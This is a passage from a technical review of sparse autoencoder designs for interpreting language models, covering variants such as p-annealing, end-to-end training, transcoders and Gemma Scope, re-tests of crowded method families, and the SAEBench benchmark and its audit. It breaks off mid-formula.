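The individual latents are more likely than their order to reflect something in the language model. The experiments with "short" showed that Gemma uses first-letter information, and Matryoshka SAEs represent it with a single latent that has far fewer gaps. Nabeshima's match between large Matryoshka SAEs and small ordinary ones is weaker evidence, because both are trained to reconstruct activations with few latents. None of these experiments tested whether "starts with S" is more basic than "short" in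 the language model itself.

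## How many other variants were there, and which came into use?

The gated, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs belong to a much larger family. In *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Shu, Wu and colleagues list 13 variants of the original SAE, six with a new architecture and seven with a new training method. A later, wider search by Lamsiyah and colleagues, which ended in October 2026, found 28 studies mainly about dictionary design.

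The search found 199 records, mostly from Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and an archive of computational linguistics. Removing duplicates and work outside its scope left 138 studies, each assigned one main topic. Of the 28 on design, one dates from 2023, five from 2024, 12 from 2025 and 10 from 2026. These figures don't show how fast the number of variants grew, because a 2024 preprint published at a conference in 2025 counts under 2025. The count of 28 may also be too low, since a paper that introduces a variant alongside a new benchmark can fall under another topic.

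Lamsiyah and colleagues sorted the 138 studies by what each one changed. At least 22 altered the geometry or structure of the dictionary, while eight altered how sparsity is controlled. The table lists some of the variants, and its descriptions of the later ones follow Lamsiyah and colleagues.

| Variant | What it changed | Defect it addressed | How it was tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| p-annealing (2024) | Bends the L1 penalty towards a count of active latents during training | Shrinkage | Chess and Othello models |
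| End-to-end (2024) | Trains the SAE to preserve the model's output | Latents that matter little to the model's predictions | GPT-2 Small and a tiny story-writing model |
| Short end-to-end finetune (2025) | Does the same, but only at the end of training | The cost of end-to-end training | Pythia-160M, Gemma 2 2B |
| Top-AFA (2025) | Calculates how many latents to use from the activation's size | TopK's fixed number of latents | Mathematical bounds, GPT-2 |
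| AdaptiveK (2026) | Predicts how complex each input is and sets the number of latents to match | TopK's fixed number of latents | Allocation across inputs, effect on the model's behaviour |
| Group Bias Adaptation (2026) | Gives groups of latents different target frequencies | Features that differ greatly in rarity | Artificial data with 128 features |
| LocA-SAE (2026) | Refines the latent values for each input | Errors made by a one-step encoder | Gemma 2 2B, against a 200-step search |

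Some of these repairs depend heavily on their assumptions being correct. Group Bias Adaptation recovered every planted feature when its target frequencies covered the true ones, but only 3.9% when they did not.

Other designs changed the form of a latent. AbsTopK allows negative values, so one latent can represent two opposites, and subspace SAEs use groups of directions where a single one may not be enough. Matching-pursuit SAEs pick latents one at a time, choosing each to explain what the earlier ones did not. Orthogonality-constrained SAEs penalise latents whose directions overlap.

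Four variants in the 2025 survey had more practical aims. Switch SAEs save computation by sending each activation to one of several smaller SAEs. Mutual Choice and Feature Choice SAEs change how they divide a fixed number of activations among tokens and latents. Feature-aligned SAEs train several dictionaries in parallel and encourage them to learn similar features.

### p-annealing

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, move gradually from the L1 penalty towards a count of active latents by raising each latent's value to a power p:

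$$L_{sparse} = \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)^p$$

At p = 1 this is the L1 penalty, and as p approaches zero it approaches a count of active latents. For two active latents with values of 4 and 0.25, the penalty on the first is 16 times the penalty on the second when p is 1, but only 1.7 times when p is 0.2, so lowering p greatly weakens the pressure to shrink strong latents. The square-root penalty described earlier keeps p at one half.

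Training at a low p from the beginning tends to get stuck in poor solutions, so p-annealing starts with p at 1 and lowers it steadily to 0.2. Because changing p also changes the size of the penalty, the method recalculates λ from recent batches to keep the penalty's strength roughly constant.

P-annealing performed about as well as gated SAEs on models trained to predict board-game moves, and it took less computation. It changes only the penalty, so Karvonen and colleagues could also combine it with the gated encoder.

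### End-to-end training

All the designs in the earlier sections are trained to reproduce an activation. Squared error gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, which may not be the ones that affect the model's predictions. Suppose an activation has a component of strength 10 that later layers ignore and a perpendicular one of strength 1 that determines the next word. An SAE that can use only one latent will represent the first and drop the one the prediction depends on, because this leaves a squared error of 1 instead of 100.

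Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, train the SAE on the prediction instead. They put its reconstruction in place of the real activation, run the rest of the language model, and minimise

$$L_{e2e} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

Here y is the model's original set of next-token probabilities, ŷ is the set it produces with the SAE inserted, and φ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical. Training updates only the SAE. In the example, this loss favours the component of strength 1.

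The same prediction can come from a different computation, however. The SAE might produce an activation that leads later layers to the right answer by a route that the model doesn't normally use. A second version therefore also compares the activations at every later layer:

$$L_{e2e+ds} = L_{e2e} + \frac{\beta}{L-l} \sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)} \rVert_2^2$$

The SAE is at layer l of an L-layer model, a⁽ᵏ⁾ is the original activation at layer k, â⁽ᵏ⁾ is the activation at that layer with the SAE in place, and β is the weight of the new term.

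Braun and colleagues compared both versions with an ordinary SAE at three layers of GPT-2 Small. At layer 6, three SAEs that raised the model's prediction loss by similar amounts differed greatly in how many latents they needed:

| Training | L0 | Latents in use | Rise in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

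At the same L0, both end-to-end versions raised the loss by less than 45% as much as the ordinary SAE did. Giving the ordinary SAE a wider dictionary or twice the data hardly helped. Shi and colleagues highlight a case from the same paper in which the ordinary SAE had 593 latents clustered around one high-variance direction, while the version that also matched later layers had two. Scrambling that direction after the first token barely affected the model's output, so most of the 593 latents described variation that the model hardly used.

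The simpler version had the problem that Braun and colleagues feared. Activations at later layers were far from the original model's, and two training runs with different random seeds learned quite different latents. Many dictionaries can evidently preserve the same output, so a good output score doesn't show that an SAE has found the model's own features. Matching the activations at later layers largely removed both problems.

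Researchers judged these SAEs by nearly the same quantity the SAEs were trained on. Braun and colleagues defend this by arguing that an explanation should account for as much of the model's performance as possible. The automated interpretability scores are more independent evidence. Scores did not differ between the ordinary SAEs and those that matched later layers when L0 was similar, but when loss was similar, the SAEs that matched later layers scored higher at two of the three layers.

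### What a short finetune showed

End-to-end training made each run two to three and a half times as long, and the increase in total computation was often larger. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, explains that researchers normally run the language model once, stop at the layer they need, and use the stored activations to train many SAEs. End-to-end training has to run the whole model again for every SAE. For six SAEs on a middle layer, running the model could take up to 48 times as much computation.

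Karvonen therefore trained SAEs normally and added the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens, a small share of a normal run. On every batch, the divergence was rescaled to give it the same weight as the squared error. The method removed 20% to 50% of the rise in prediction loss that the SAE had caused. On Gemma 2 2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training when 40 or more latents were active, but did worse with 20.

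Adjusting the language model slightly around a finished SAE gave much of the same improvement, and combining such methods added little. Karvonen concludes that ordinary SAEs share one error that is easy to correct. If so, much of the gain from end-to-end training did not require a different dictionary. After the finetune, scores rose on some practical tasks and fell on others.

### A comparison that nobody made

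Gated and end-to-end SAEs appeared within weeks of each other in 2024. Each reached similar fidelity to an SAE with the original L1 penalty while using roughly half as many active latents. Shi and colleagues found no matched comparison between the two methods and no test of whether their gains add together when the methods are combined. Braun and colleagues mention gated SAEs only as related work, and their own end-to-end SAEs kept the L1 penalty, which shrinks latent activations.

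Karvonen's experiments suggest that the two improvements are at least partly separate, because the finetune also helped TopK SAEs, which have no such shrinkage to repair. But TopK SAEs differ from the gated design, and these results don't show which of the two 2024 methods was better.

### Transcoders and crosscoders

A transcoder takes the input of a feed-forward block, one of the two kinds of block in each layer, and uses sparse latents to predict the block's output. It therefore approximates a step of the computation instead of a stored state, which makes it easier to trace how latents affect each other. If an earlier latent has value z and writes along direction d, and a later latent reads along direction u, the direct contribution of the first to the second is z(d · u). Only z depends on the input. With an SAE, the same path would run through the block itself, whose effect changes from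 one input to the next. Studies disagree about whether transcoders are less faithful than SAEs. Shi and colleagues report that the inventors of transcoders found them as good as SAEs or better on GPT-2 Small and two Pythia models, while a team at Google DeepMind found them worse at all six layers it tested in Gemma 2 2B. Each group may have tuned its preferred method more carefully.

A crosscoder decomposes several layers at once. Features often persist from one layer to the next, so separate SAEs have to relearn them at each layer, whereas a single crosscoder latent can read from and write to many layers. Anthropic introduced the design in 2024 and found that, on an 18-layer model, it reached a lower loss than separate SAEs with the same total number of latents. In large training runs, however, it needed about twice as much computation as the separate SAEs to reach a given loss. A cross-layer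 transcoder combines the crosscoder with the transcoder. Each of its latents reads from one layer and helps predict the output of the feed-forward blocks at that layer and every later one.

### Which designs the large releases used

Training SAEs on a whole language model is expensive, so the methods used in large releases indicate which variants researchers trusted. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 SAEs covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models, or over 2,000 counting different levels of sparsity, using more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. They chose JumpReLU because it had a slightly better trade-off than the alternatives and let the number of active latents vary between tokens. They also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, because generating them again would have cost at least ten times as much as keeping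 them. Full end-to-end training could not have reused the stored activations.

Google DeepMind (2025) announced a second release on 19 December, covering Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, kept JumpReLU but repaired two of its known weaknesses. The first was that its L0 was hard to set. They replaced the penalty on the number of active latents with

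$$\lambda\, \frac{2}{L_0^*} \big(\lVert f(x) \rVert_0 - L_0^*\big)^2$$

where L₀* is the target. With a target of 50, the penalty is zero at 50 active latents and 4λ at either 40 or 60. The second weakness was the small group of latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens. An extra penalty on frequent latents removed them entirely.

The recipe also includes Matryoshka training for all the SAEs and the short end-to-end finetune for a few. The release also has transcoders for every layer, crosscoders covering four layers of each model, and cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest models. Many of the transcoders have an added linear path from input to output, which improved their fidelity because the latents no longer had to represent the linear part of the block.

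OpenAI used TopK with the auxiliary loss for its SAEs on GPT-2 Small and GPT-4. Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders for its attribution graphs, which map how latents contribute to an answer.

None of these recipes uses the gated encoder, p-annealing, Switch, Mutual Choice, Feature Choice or feature-aligned training. JumpReLU succeeded the gated encoder, but the others had no obvious successor. Most of the 2025 and 2026 designs in the table came too late for the first Gemma Scope, and some came too late for the second.

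This record is only modest evidence of quality, because laboratories mostly adopted their own inventions. Even Matryoshka SAEs reached Gemma Scope 2 through a shared author, Neel Nanda. Adoption by outsiders is stronger evidence. DeepMind adopted crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders from Anthropic, and the end-to-end finetune from independent researchers. Both Gemma Scope releases also start each latent's encoder and decoder in the same direction, one of OpenAI's remedies for dead latents. Small training tricks like this seem to have spread more easily than complete architectures.

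Gemma Scope 2 is the clearest case of fixes accumulating, since one recipe addresses shrinkage, drifting L0, overactive latents and absorption. But McDougall and colleagues did not compare SAEs with and without each fix, apart from the linear path in the transcoders, so they did not measure the benefit of combining them. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page presents Matryoshka training as a way to "resolve flaws", while the technical paper lists whether it helps with feature splitting as an open question. The SAEs have target L0s of 10 to 150, below the value of about 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated was right for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2b. The right value may differ for Gemma 3, but if it is similar, many of these SAEs mix features.

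## What did re-tests find in other crowded families of methods?

Most of the evidence for new SAE designs comes from the teams that invented them. Each team chose the language models, settings and rival designs for its own comparison. Other areas of machine learning have been in the same position, with dozens of variants of one method and steadily rising published scores. In several of these areas, researchers later re-tested many published methods under one protocol. Some re-tests found almost no real gain, and others confirmed a few gains. One found that the field's goal could not be achieved without further assumptions.

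### How a reality-check study works

The researchers put all the methods into one codebase, with the same network, data and training procedure. They give each method the same budget for tuning its hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. They train with several random seeds because the starting weights and data order can change the result. They include an old, simple method as a baseline and tune it properly. They choose settings using data kept separate from the final test data.

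Equal tuning matters because the best of many attempts usually looks good. Suppose that two methods are equally good, and that each choice of settings gives a random score spread evenly between 0 and 100. The expected best score after n attempts is

$$\frac{100\,n}{n+1}$$

Suppose two methods are identical, and each setting tried gives a score equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. A researcher who tries 19 settings for the new method and 4 for the old one should expect best scores of 95 and 80, so the new method would appear 15 points better on average.

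### Gains that mostly disappeared

Metric learning, used for tasks such as image search, trains a network to turn images into points, with similar images close together. The contrastive loss, from 2006, pulls images of the same class to within one set distance of each other and pushes images of different classes beyond another. Many later papers reported methods with more than twice its accuracy.

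In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) re-tested 13 losses on three image collections. They tuned each loss with 50 rounds of automated search, using only the training classes, and then ran training ten times with the best settings. Accuracy barely changed across losses published between 2006 and 2019. On a collection of bird photographs, the nearest image belonged to the right class 68.1% of the time with the contrastive loss, more often than with any newer loss. On the other two collections, the best newer losses beat it by three to four percentage points.

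The published gains had several sources. One widely cited paper tested its method on a stronger network than its rivals had used, and that network already scored almost eight points higher on the bird photographs before any metric learning. Most papers tuned their settings on the test set because they had no separate validation data. Some of the low scores for the old losses seem to come from a 2016 implementation that used only a small fraction of the available pairs and triplets of images and set one parameter to 1, when the best value is around 0.1. Later papers copied these scores instead of running the old losses again.

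One of the field's standard measures was also misleading. It compares clusters of points with the true classes, and its scores tend to be high when there are many classes. On a dataset with about 20,000 classes, untrained networks scored between 73 and 81 out of 100.

Domain generalisation had a similar problem with its baseline. Its goal is a classifier that works on a kind of data missing from its training, such as sketches when it has seen only photographs, paintings and cartoons. The simplest approach, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools all the training data and trains as usual. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ERM with eight specialised algorithms on seven data sets. The researchers tried 20 random settings per algorithm for each test domain and repeated the study to run it three times, training 45,900 networks in total. When they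 chose settings using the training domains, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy and the specialised algorithms averaged between 65.5% and 67.2%.

Choosing settings is especially hard in this field because researchers are not supposed to have data from the new domain. Invariant risk minimisation, one of the eight algorithms, beat ERM by 70.2% to 58.5% on a set of coloured digits when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using data from the test domain, which the algorithm was meant to do without. When they used a mixture of the training domains instead, it scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard an algorithm as incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings. They also released their code as a testbed to which other researchers could add new algorithms.

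An earlier study of generative adversarial networks (GANs) had a less clear result. A GAN trains one network to produce images and a second to distinguish them from real ones. In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues compared seven losses on four data sets, with one main architecture and 100 random settings per loss, then retrained the best version of each 50 times. They found no evidence that any loss consistently beat the non-saturating loss from the original GAN paper. With enough tuning, a worse loss could beat a better one that had been tuned less.

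The losses still differed in quality, although none was consistently best. The scores measure how far the generated images are from real ones, so lower is better. The Wasserstein GAN had a slightly better average than the original on handwritten digits (6.7 against 6.8) and a much better one on celebrity faces (41.3 against 55.0). It was also ahead on the other two data sets, though it was more sensitive to settings carried over from another data set. A modified version of it was the best of the seven on faces, at 30.0, and the worst on digits, at 20.3. Lucic and colleagues recommend reporting the whole distribution of scores for a given tuning budget, because a single best score doesn't show how sensitive a method is to its settings.

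### Small gains that survived

Researchers have also proposed many improvements to the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Fedus, Narang and colleagues tested dozens of them against a model with 223 million parameters. Most did not meaningfully help. Some of the exceptions were small changes, such as the SwiGLU activation function and a simpler form of normalisation called RMSNorm. Others made the model larger or slower, or came from the codebase the team used for its tests. To rule out mistakes, the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new implementations. The six who replied all confirmed that the code was correct.

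SwiGLU and RMSNorm have lasted. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, list both as part of the standard design used in the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models. They used this design as the baseline when they tested 19 newer modifications at 1.2 billion parameters, and they compared average accuracy on 12 tasks.

Zhao and colleagues first trained the baseline three times to see how much its score varied by chance, and found a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points. Six modifications were more than two standard deviations better than the baseline, six were more than two worse, and seven were in between. With 19 tests at the usual 5% level, the probability of at least one false positive is

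$$1 - 0.95^{19} \approx 62\%$$

After a correction for this, two gains remained, of 0.9 and 0.7 points. The modification with the smaller gain then failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters.

This standard may have been too strict. Seven promising modifications trained successfully at 3 billion parameters, and all beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points, including two whose results at the smaller size had been indistinguishable from noise. However, the team trained the larger baseline only once, and an unlucky baseline run would make all seven look better than they are.

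The study also found that loss on held-out text could be a poor predictor of task performance. One modification, which replaced the usual way of weighting earlier tokens, raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered average accuracy by 16 points.

Optimisers, the rules for adjusting a network's weights during training, followed a similar pattern. AdamW has long been the standard, and many newer optimisers claimed to be 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, which first appeared in 2025, compared 11 optimisers, including AdamW, on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned one hyperparameter at a time and repeated the process until nothing improved. To compare speeds, they estimated how many training tokens AdamW would need to match the other optimiser's final loss:

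$$\text{speedup} = \frac{\text{tokens needed by AdamW}}{\text{tokens used by the other optimiser}}$$

If AdamW needs 13 billion tokens to match what another optimiser achieves with 10 billion, the speedup is 1.3.

In one re-test of optimisers, tuning only the learning rate in a popular AdamW recipe made training a small model up to twice as fast, matching the speedup claimed for many new optimisers. No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the advantage fell to about 1.1 times. The inventors of one optimiser, Soap, had tuned AdamW separately in their own comparison, and their claimed speedup of 1.4 times was among the closest to the re-test's results.

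Researchers then tried to stop the advantage from shrinking. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, kept the overall size of each weight matrix fixed during training. At 1.2 billion parameters, this raised the advantage of Muon, one of the best of the newer optimisers, from about 10% to between 20% and 30%. Weak baselines remained a problem, though. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) re-examines a different modification of Muon and reports that about 90% of its gain at small scale came from unequal tuning. The remaining gain was small but grew with model size.

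### Disentanglement: a goal that needed more assumptions

The closest parallel to SAE research is work on disentanglement, in which researchers also tried to recover hidden factors from unlabeled data. A picture of a car depends on factors such as the type of car and the angle of view. Researchers wanted a network trained only on pictures to represent each one as a short list of numbers, one per factor, so that turning the car would change only one number. Disentanglement, like "feature" in SAE research, had no agreed definition, and researchers used several competing measures of it.

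Most methods were versions of the variational autoencoder. Its encoder turns an image into a probability distribution over short lists of numbers, and its decoder reconstructs the image from a list drawn from that distribution. The loss combines reconstruction error with a penalty that favours a simple distribution in which the numbers are independent. One variant multiplied this penalty by a constant, and others penalised dependence between the numbers differently.

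Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method of this kind can work on all data. Suppose that every image depends on two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, each following a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two new factors:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

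The new factors are also independent and have the same normal distribution. Anyone who knows u₁ and u₂ can calculate z₁ and z₂, so a process that starts from the new factors can produce the same images with the same probabilities. Nobody can tell which pair is real, even with unlimited images. A network that gives z₁ and z₂ one number each has disentangled that pair, but each of its numbers mixes u₁ and u₂.

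Normal distributions keep the example simple because rotating the factors leaves their distribution unchanged, but the theorem covers any independent factors with a probability density. For instance, one can convert two uniform factors to normal ones, rotate those and convert back. This gives two new independent uniform factors, each of which depends on both originals.

The theorem does not rule out success on data that suits a method's inductive bias, its built-in tendency toward some solutions over others. SAEs are biased toward sparse solutions. If z₁ and z₂ are usually zero and seldom active together, they are sparser than u₁ and u₂, which are both active whenever either z₁ or z₂ is, so SAE training would favor the originals. This helps only if a language model's features are sparse in this way.

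Locatello and colleagues tested how well the existing biases worked by training six methods at six penalty strengths on seven data sets, with 50 random seeds for each combination. This gave more than 12,000 models, all with the same architecture. The data sets contained images with known factors, so they could score every model on six measures of disentanglement.

The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores, averaged over data sets and measures. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. In many cases, a lucky seed was enough for a run with a poor penalty strength to beat one with a good strength. Locatello and colleagues concluded that strength and seed seemed to matter more than the method, which is true of the two combined, but strength added only 22 percentage points. The split would have been different if they had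 tested a wider or narrower range of strengths.

A bigger problem was that, although some of the 12,000 models scored well, nobody could identify them without labels for the factors the models were supposed to discover. Reconstruction error and other quantities that need no labels had no clear relationship with the disentanglement scores. The researchers also tried choosing settings on one data set, where the factors were known, and using them on another. Models chosen this way did at least as well as randomly chosen ones only 59.3% of the time, or 54.9% when the disentanglement measure changed too.

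The methods largely achieved what their losses rewarded, but this success generally did not carry over even to a closely related quantity. With stronger penalties, the numbers drawn at random from the encoder's distribution were generally less correlated. In practice, researchers use the averages of the distribution instead, and these generally became more correlated, except in the one method that penalised the correlation between averages directly.

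Locatello and colleagues also tested whether disentanglement lets later classifiers learn from fewer labelled examples, as its advocates had expected. For each model, they divided a classifier's accuracy after 100 examples by its accuracy after 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. This is only limited evidence against disentanglement, because the methods did not reliably produce disentangled models. The test also left out other possible benefits, such as interpretability.

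After this result, some researchers kept the goal of disentanglement but stopped trying to reach it from unlabelled images alone. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), by Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, describes work that added a small number of labels or weaker forms of supervision. Another group proposed using the stability of a method's results to choose between models without labels. The commentary also cites studies in which disentanglement had helped with fair classification and abstract visual reasoning.

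### What re-tests can miss

Researchers disagree about whether treating methods equally means giving them the same hyperparameters. Fedus and colleagues kept hyperparameters fixed for almost all modifications because they thought a useful improvement should not depend on delicate tuning. As a check, they tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, and the best still did worse than the baseline. Wen and colleagues argue that shared settings are unfair. In their optimiser benchmark, the best value of one hyperparameter was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW.

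Comparing methods at fixed settings shows what happens when someone swaps in a new method and changes nothing else, while tuning each method separately shows how good each can be. Separate tuning is usually fairer for SAEs, because the same penalty strength can give two designs very different L0 values.

The winner can also depend on how researchers compare the methods. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) reports that Muon beat AdamW in all 20 paired comparisons when both used the same amount of data. When the comparison used training time instead, AdamW won on language, because Muon's calculations took more than half of the training time in that implementation.

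Careful re-tests can contradict each other. Wen and colleagues found that the optimiser Muon did better than the optimiser Mars, while a second benchmark from about the same time found the opposite. Wen's team attributes most of the disagreement to batch size, since the other team did its most thorough tuning with much smaller batches.

A re-test that finds no difference may also have covered too few conditions. Lucic and colleagues used one main architecture and warned that some GAN losses might do better in conditions they had not explored. Zhao and colleagues noted that two modifications that failed in their tests had reportedly succeeded in much larger models.

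### A checklist for SAE comparisons

These studies suggest questions to ask about any comparison of SAEs, whether it comes from a variant's inventor or a shared benchmark such as SAEBench.

- Did the researchers tune the older designs as carefully as the new one? A TopK SAE without its auxiliary loss is a weak baseline, for example.
- Is the difference larger than the variation between random seeds? One SAE per design cannot answer this.
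- How many designs, models and measures did the researchers compare? With 20 comparisons, one apparent success may be luck.
- Could someone have chosen the settings without knowing the answer? Setting L0 to the true number of active features, for example, is possible only on artificial data.
- What would an untrained network or a random dictionary score on the same measure?
- Does the ranking stay the same at other values of L0, on other language models, and for an equal amount of computation?
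- Does the new design also beat a simple method that uses no SAE at all? In domain generalisation, comparing the specialised algorithms only with each other would have hidden the main result.

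## What did SAEBench find, and can its rankings be trusted?

*SAEBench*, released in full in March 2025, gave SAE research a large shared comparison. Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and 13 colleagues trained seven designs on the same data and scored them on eight metrics, most of which play no part in SAE training. The newer designs usually beat the original, and Matryoshka SAEs led on more metrics than any other design. In May 2026 David Chanin, one of the 13, published an audit of the benchmark. It found that two of the eight metrics are unfit for ranking SAEs and that most of the others are noisier than researchers had assumed.

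The seven designs are ReLU (the original SAE, with an L1 penalty), gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, p-annealing and Matryoshka. The team trained each design on a middle layer of each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and six target values of L0 from 20 to 640. This produced 252 SAEs, all trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

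SAEBench meets several of the conditions for a reality-check study, but not all. It used the same learning rate for every design instead of tuning each one separately. It also trained only one SAE per combination, so its results can't be used to measure how much scores vary between training runs.

### The eight metrics

| Metric | How it works |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replaces activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measures how well the language model still predicts text |
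| Automated interpretability | A language model describes a latent from passages that activate it, then uses the description to pick out which of 14 other passages do |
| Feature absorption | Measures how much of a word's first-letter information comes from latents other than the main ones for that letter |
| Sparse probing | Classifies texts using only one, two or five latents |
| RAVEL | Edits latents to change one fact, such as moving Paris to Japan, and checks that other facts, such as its people speaking French, stay the same |
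| Unlearning | Forces latents linked to dangerous biology to negative values and measures the loss of biology knowledge, while accuracy on other subjects stays above 99% |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Switches off a few latents to remove an unwanted cue from a classifier |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Switches off the latents most relevant to one class of text and compares the damage to that class's classifier with the damage to the others |

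The absorption metric improves on the original first-letter test by also counting cases where the general latent still fires weakly or where several latents share the absorbed feature.

Sparse probing tests whether a concept that people can name has a latent of its own. Its 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising a profession from a biography or a programming language from code, are drawn from five collections of text. For each task, the benchmark runs 4,000 training texts through the SAE and averages each latent's value over the tokens of each text. It then picks the k latents whose averages differ most between texts where the answer is yes and texts where it is no. The benchmark trains a simple classifier on those k latents alone and uses its accuracy on 1,000 new texts as the score. With k = 1, the classifier amounts to a threshold on a single latent.

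SCR tests whether an SAE keeps two concepts apart. Suppose the concepts are profession and gender. The benchmark trains a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so the classifier can rely on either concept. It then finds the N latents that contribute most to predicting gender, sets them to zero, and tests the classifier on a balanced set that includes female professors and male nurses. The score is

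$$S = \frac{A_{abl} - A_{base}}{A_{oracle} - A_{base}}$$

where A_base is the accuracy before the latents are switched off, A_abl is the accuracy afterwards, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If these are 70%, 80% and 95%, the score is 10/25, or 0.4. A high score requires the chosen latents to contain most of the information about gender and little about profession.

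TPP extends the idea to data without such a correlation. If switching off the "books" latents lowers the books classifier's accuracy by 20 points and the other classifiers' accuracy by 2, the score for that class is 0.18.

### How the variants ranked

The main results come from the widest SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. When fewer than 100 latents were active, BatchTopK reconstructed best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. With 100 to 500 active, the first five reconstructed about equally well, and p-annealing and ReLU still did worse.

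The ReLU SAE also scored worse than every newer design on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. It did about as well as the others on unlearning, and ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 got the best scores on sparse probing with a single latent. Researchers usually allow fewer active latents than that, but finding one latent per concept is close to what SAEs are for, so the result weakens the case for the newer designs.

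When L0 was between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs had the best scores on five of the eight metrics (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP), despite their middling reconstruction. The web page that accompanies *SAEBench*, however, lists them as only "near best" on sparse probing, and according to the page their advantages may shrink or vanish in smaller dictionaries. It also reports that the designs aimed at better reconstruction (TopK, BatchTopK, p-annealing, gated and JumpReLU) were often hard to tell apart on the benchmark.

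Matryoshka SAEs often lost their lead above an L0 of 200. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are correct that the right L0 for this layer is about 200 to 250, Matryoshka's best results come from a range where all the designs mix features.

Widening the dictionary from 4,000 to 65,000 latents had mixed effects. Automated interpretability and loss recovered generally improved for every design. Absorption got worse for all of them, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and SCR scores fell for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka. DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs, with up to a million latents, also did worse on absorption, SCR and TPP as they got wider. SAEBench suggests that feature splitting may be the cause. Another possible cause is that the wider SAEs had no more training data than the narrow ones, and SAEBench notes that larger dictionaries may benefit from longer training.

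On the much smaller Pythia-160M, reconstruction results were similar, but Matryoshka's advantage on SCR disappeared, and the other metrics that rely on labelled concepts also showed different patterns. The team attributes this to small models representing concepts such as professions only weakly, which leaves an SAE little to find. This is plausible, but it means that the ranking of designs is based on one layer of one language model.

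SAEBench's absorption rankings changed when the baseline SAEs were trained better. In a preliminary version from December 2024, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and the team concluded that the field's new designs had made the problem significantly worse. For the full release, they trained the ReLU SAEs with a better recipe, and these had the most absorption of any design. The team believes the earlier ReLU SAEs scored well because many of their latents were dead.

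### How much a score changes by chance

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined SAEBench by repeating evaluations of the same SAE, following scores during training, and comparing scores with the truth on artificial data. The audit covers SCR, TPP, RAVEL, automated interpretability, sparse probing and sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that joined SAEBench after its publication and has 113 tasks and more carefully tuned classifiers. The audit leaves out unlearning, which needs a chat model, and absorption, which Chanin regards as a test for one defect rather than a general measure of quality.

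For the repeated evaluations, Chanin ran each metric five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed. The seed affects, for example, which texts and latents the evaluation samples. Since the SAE stays the same, any difference between runs is noise. The table gives this noise as a percentage of the average score, and the smallest score difference between two SAEs that one run of each can distinguish from noise.

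| Metric | Average score | Noise | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

The last column comes from a standard statistical test. If s is the standard deviation of a metric over the five runs, the minimum reliable difference is

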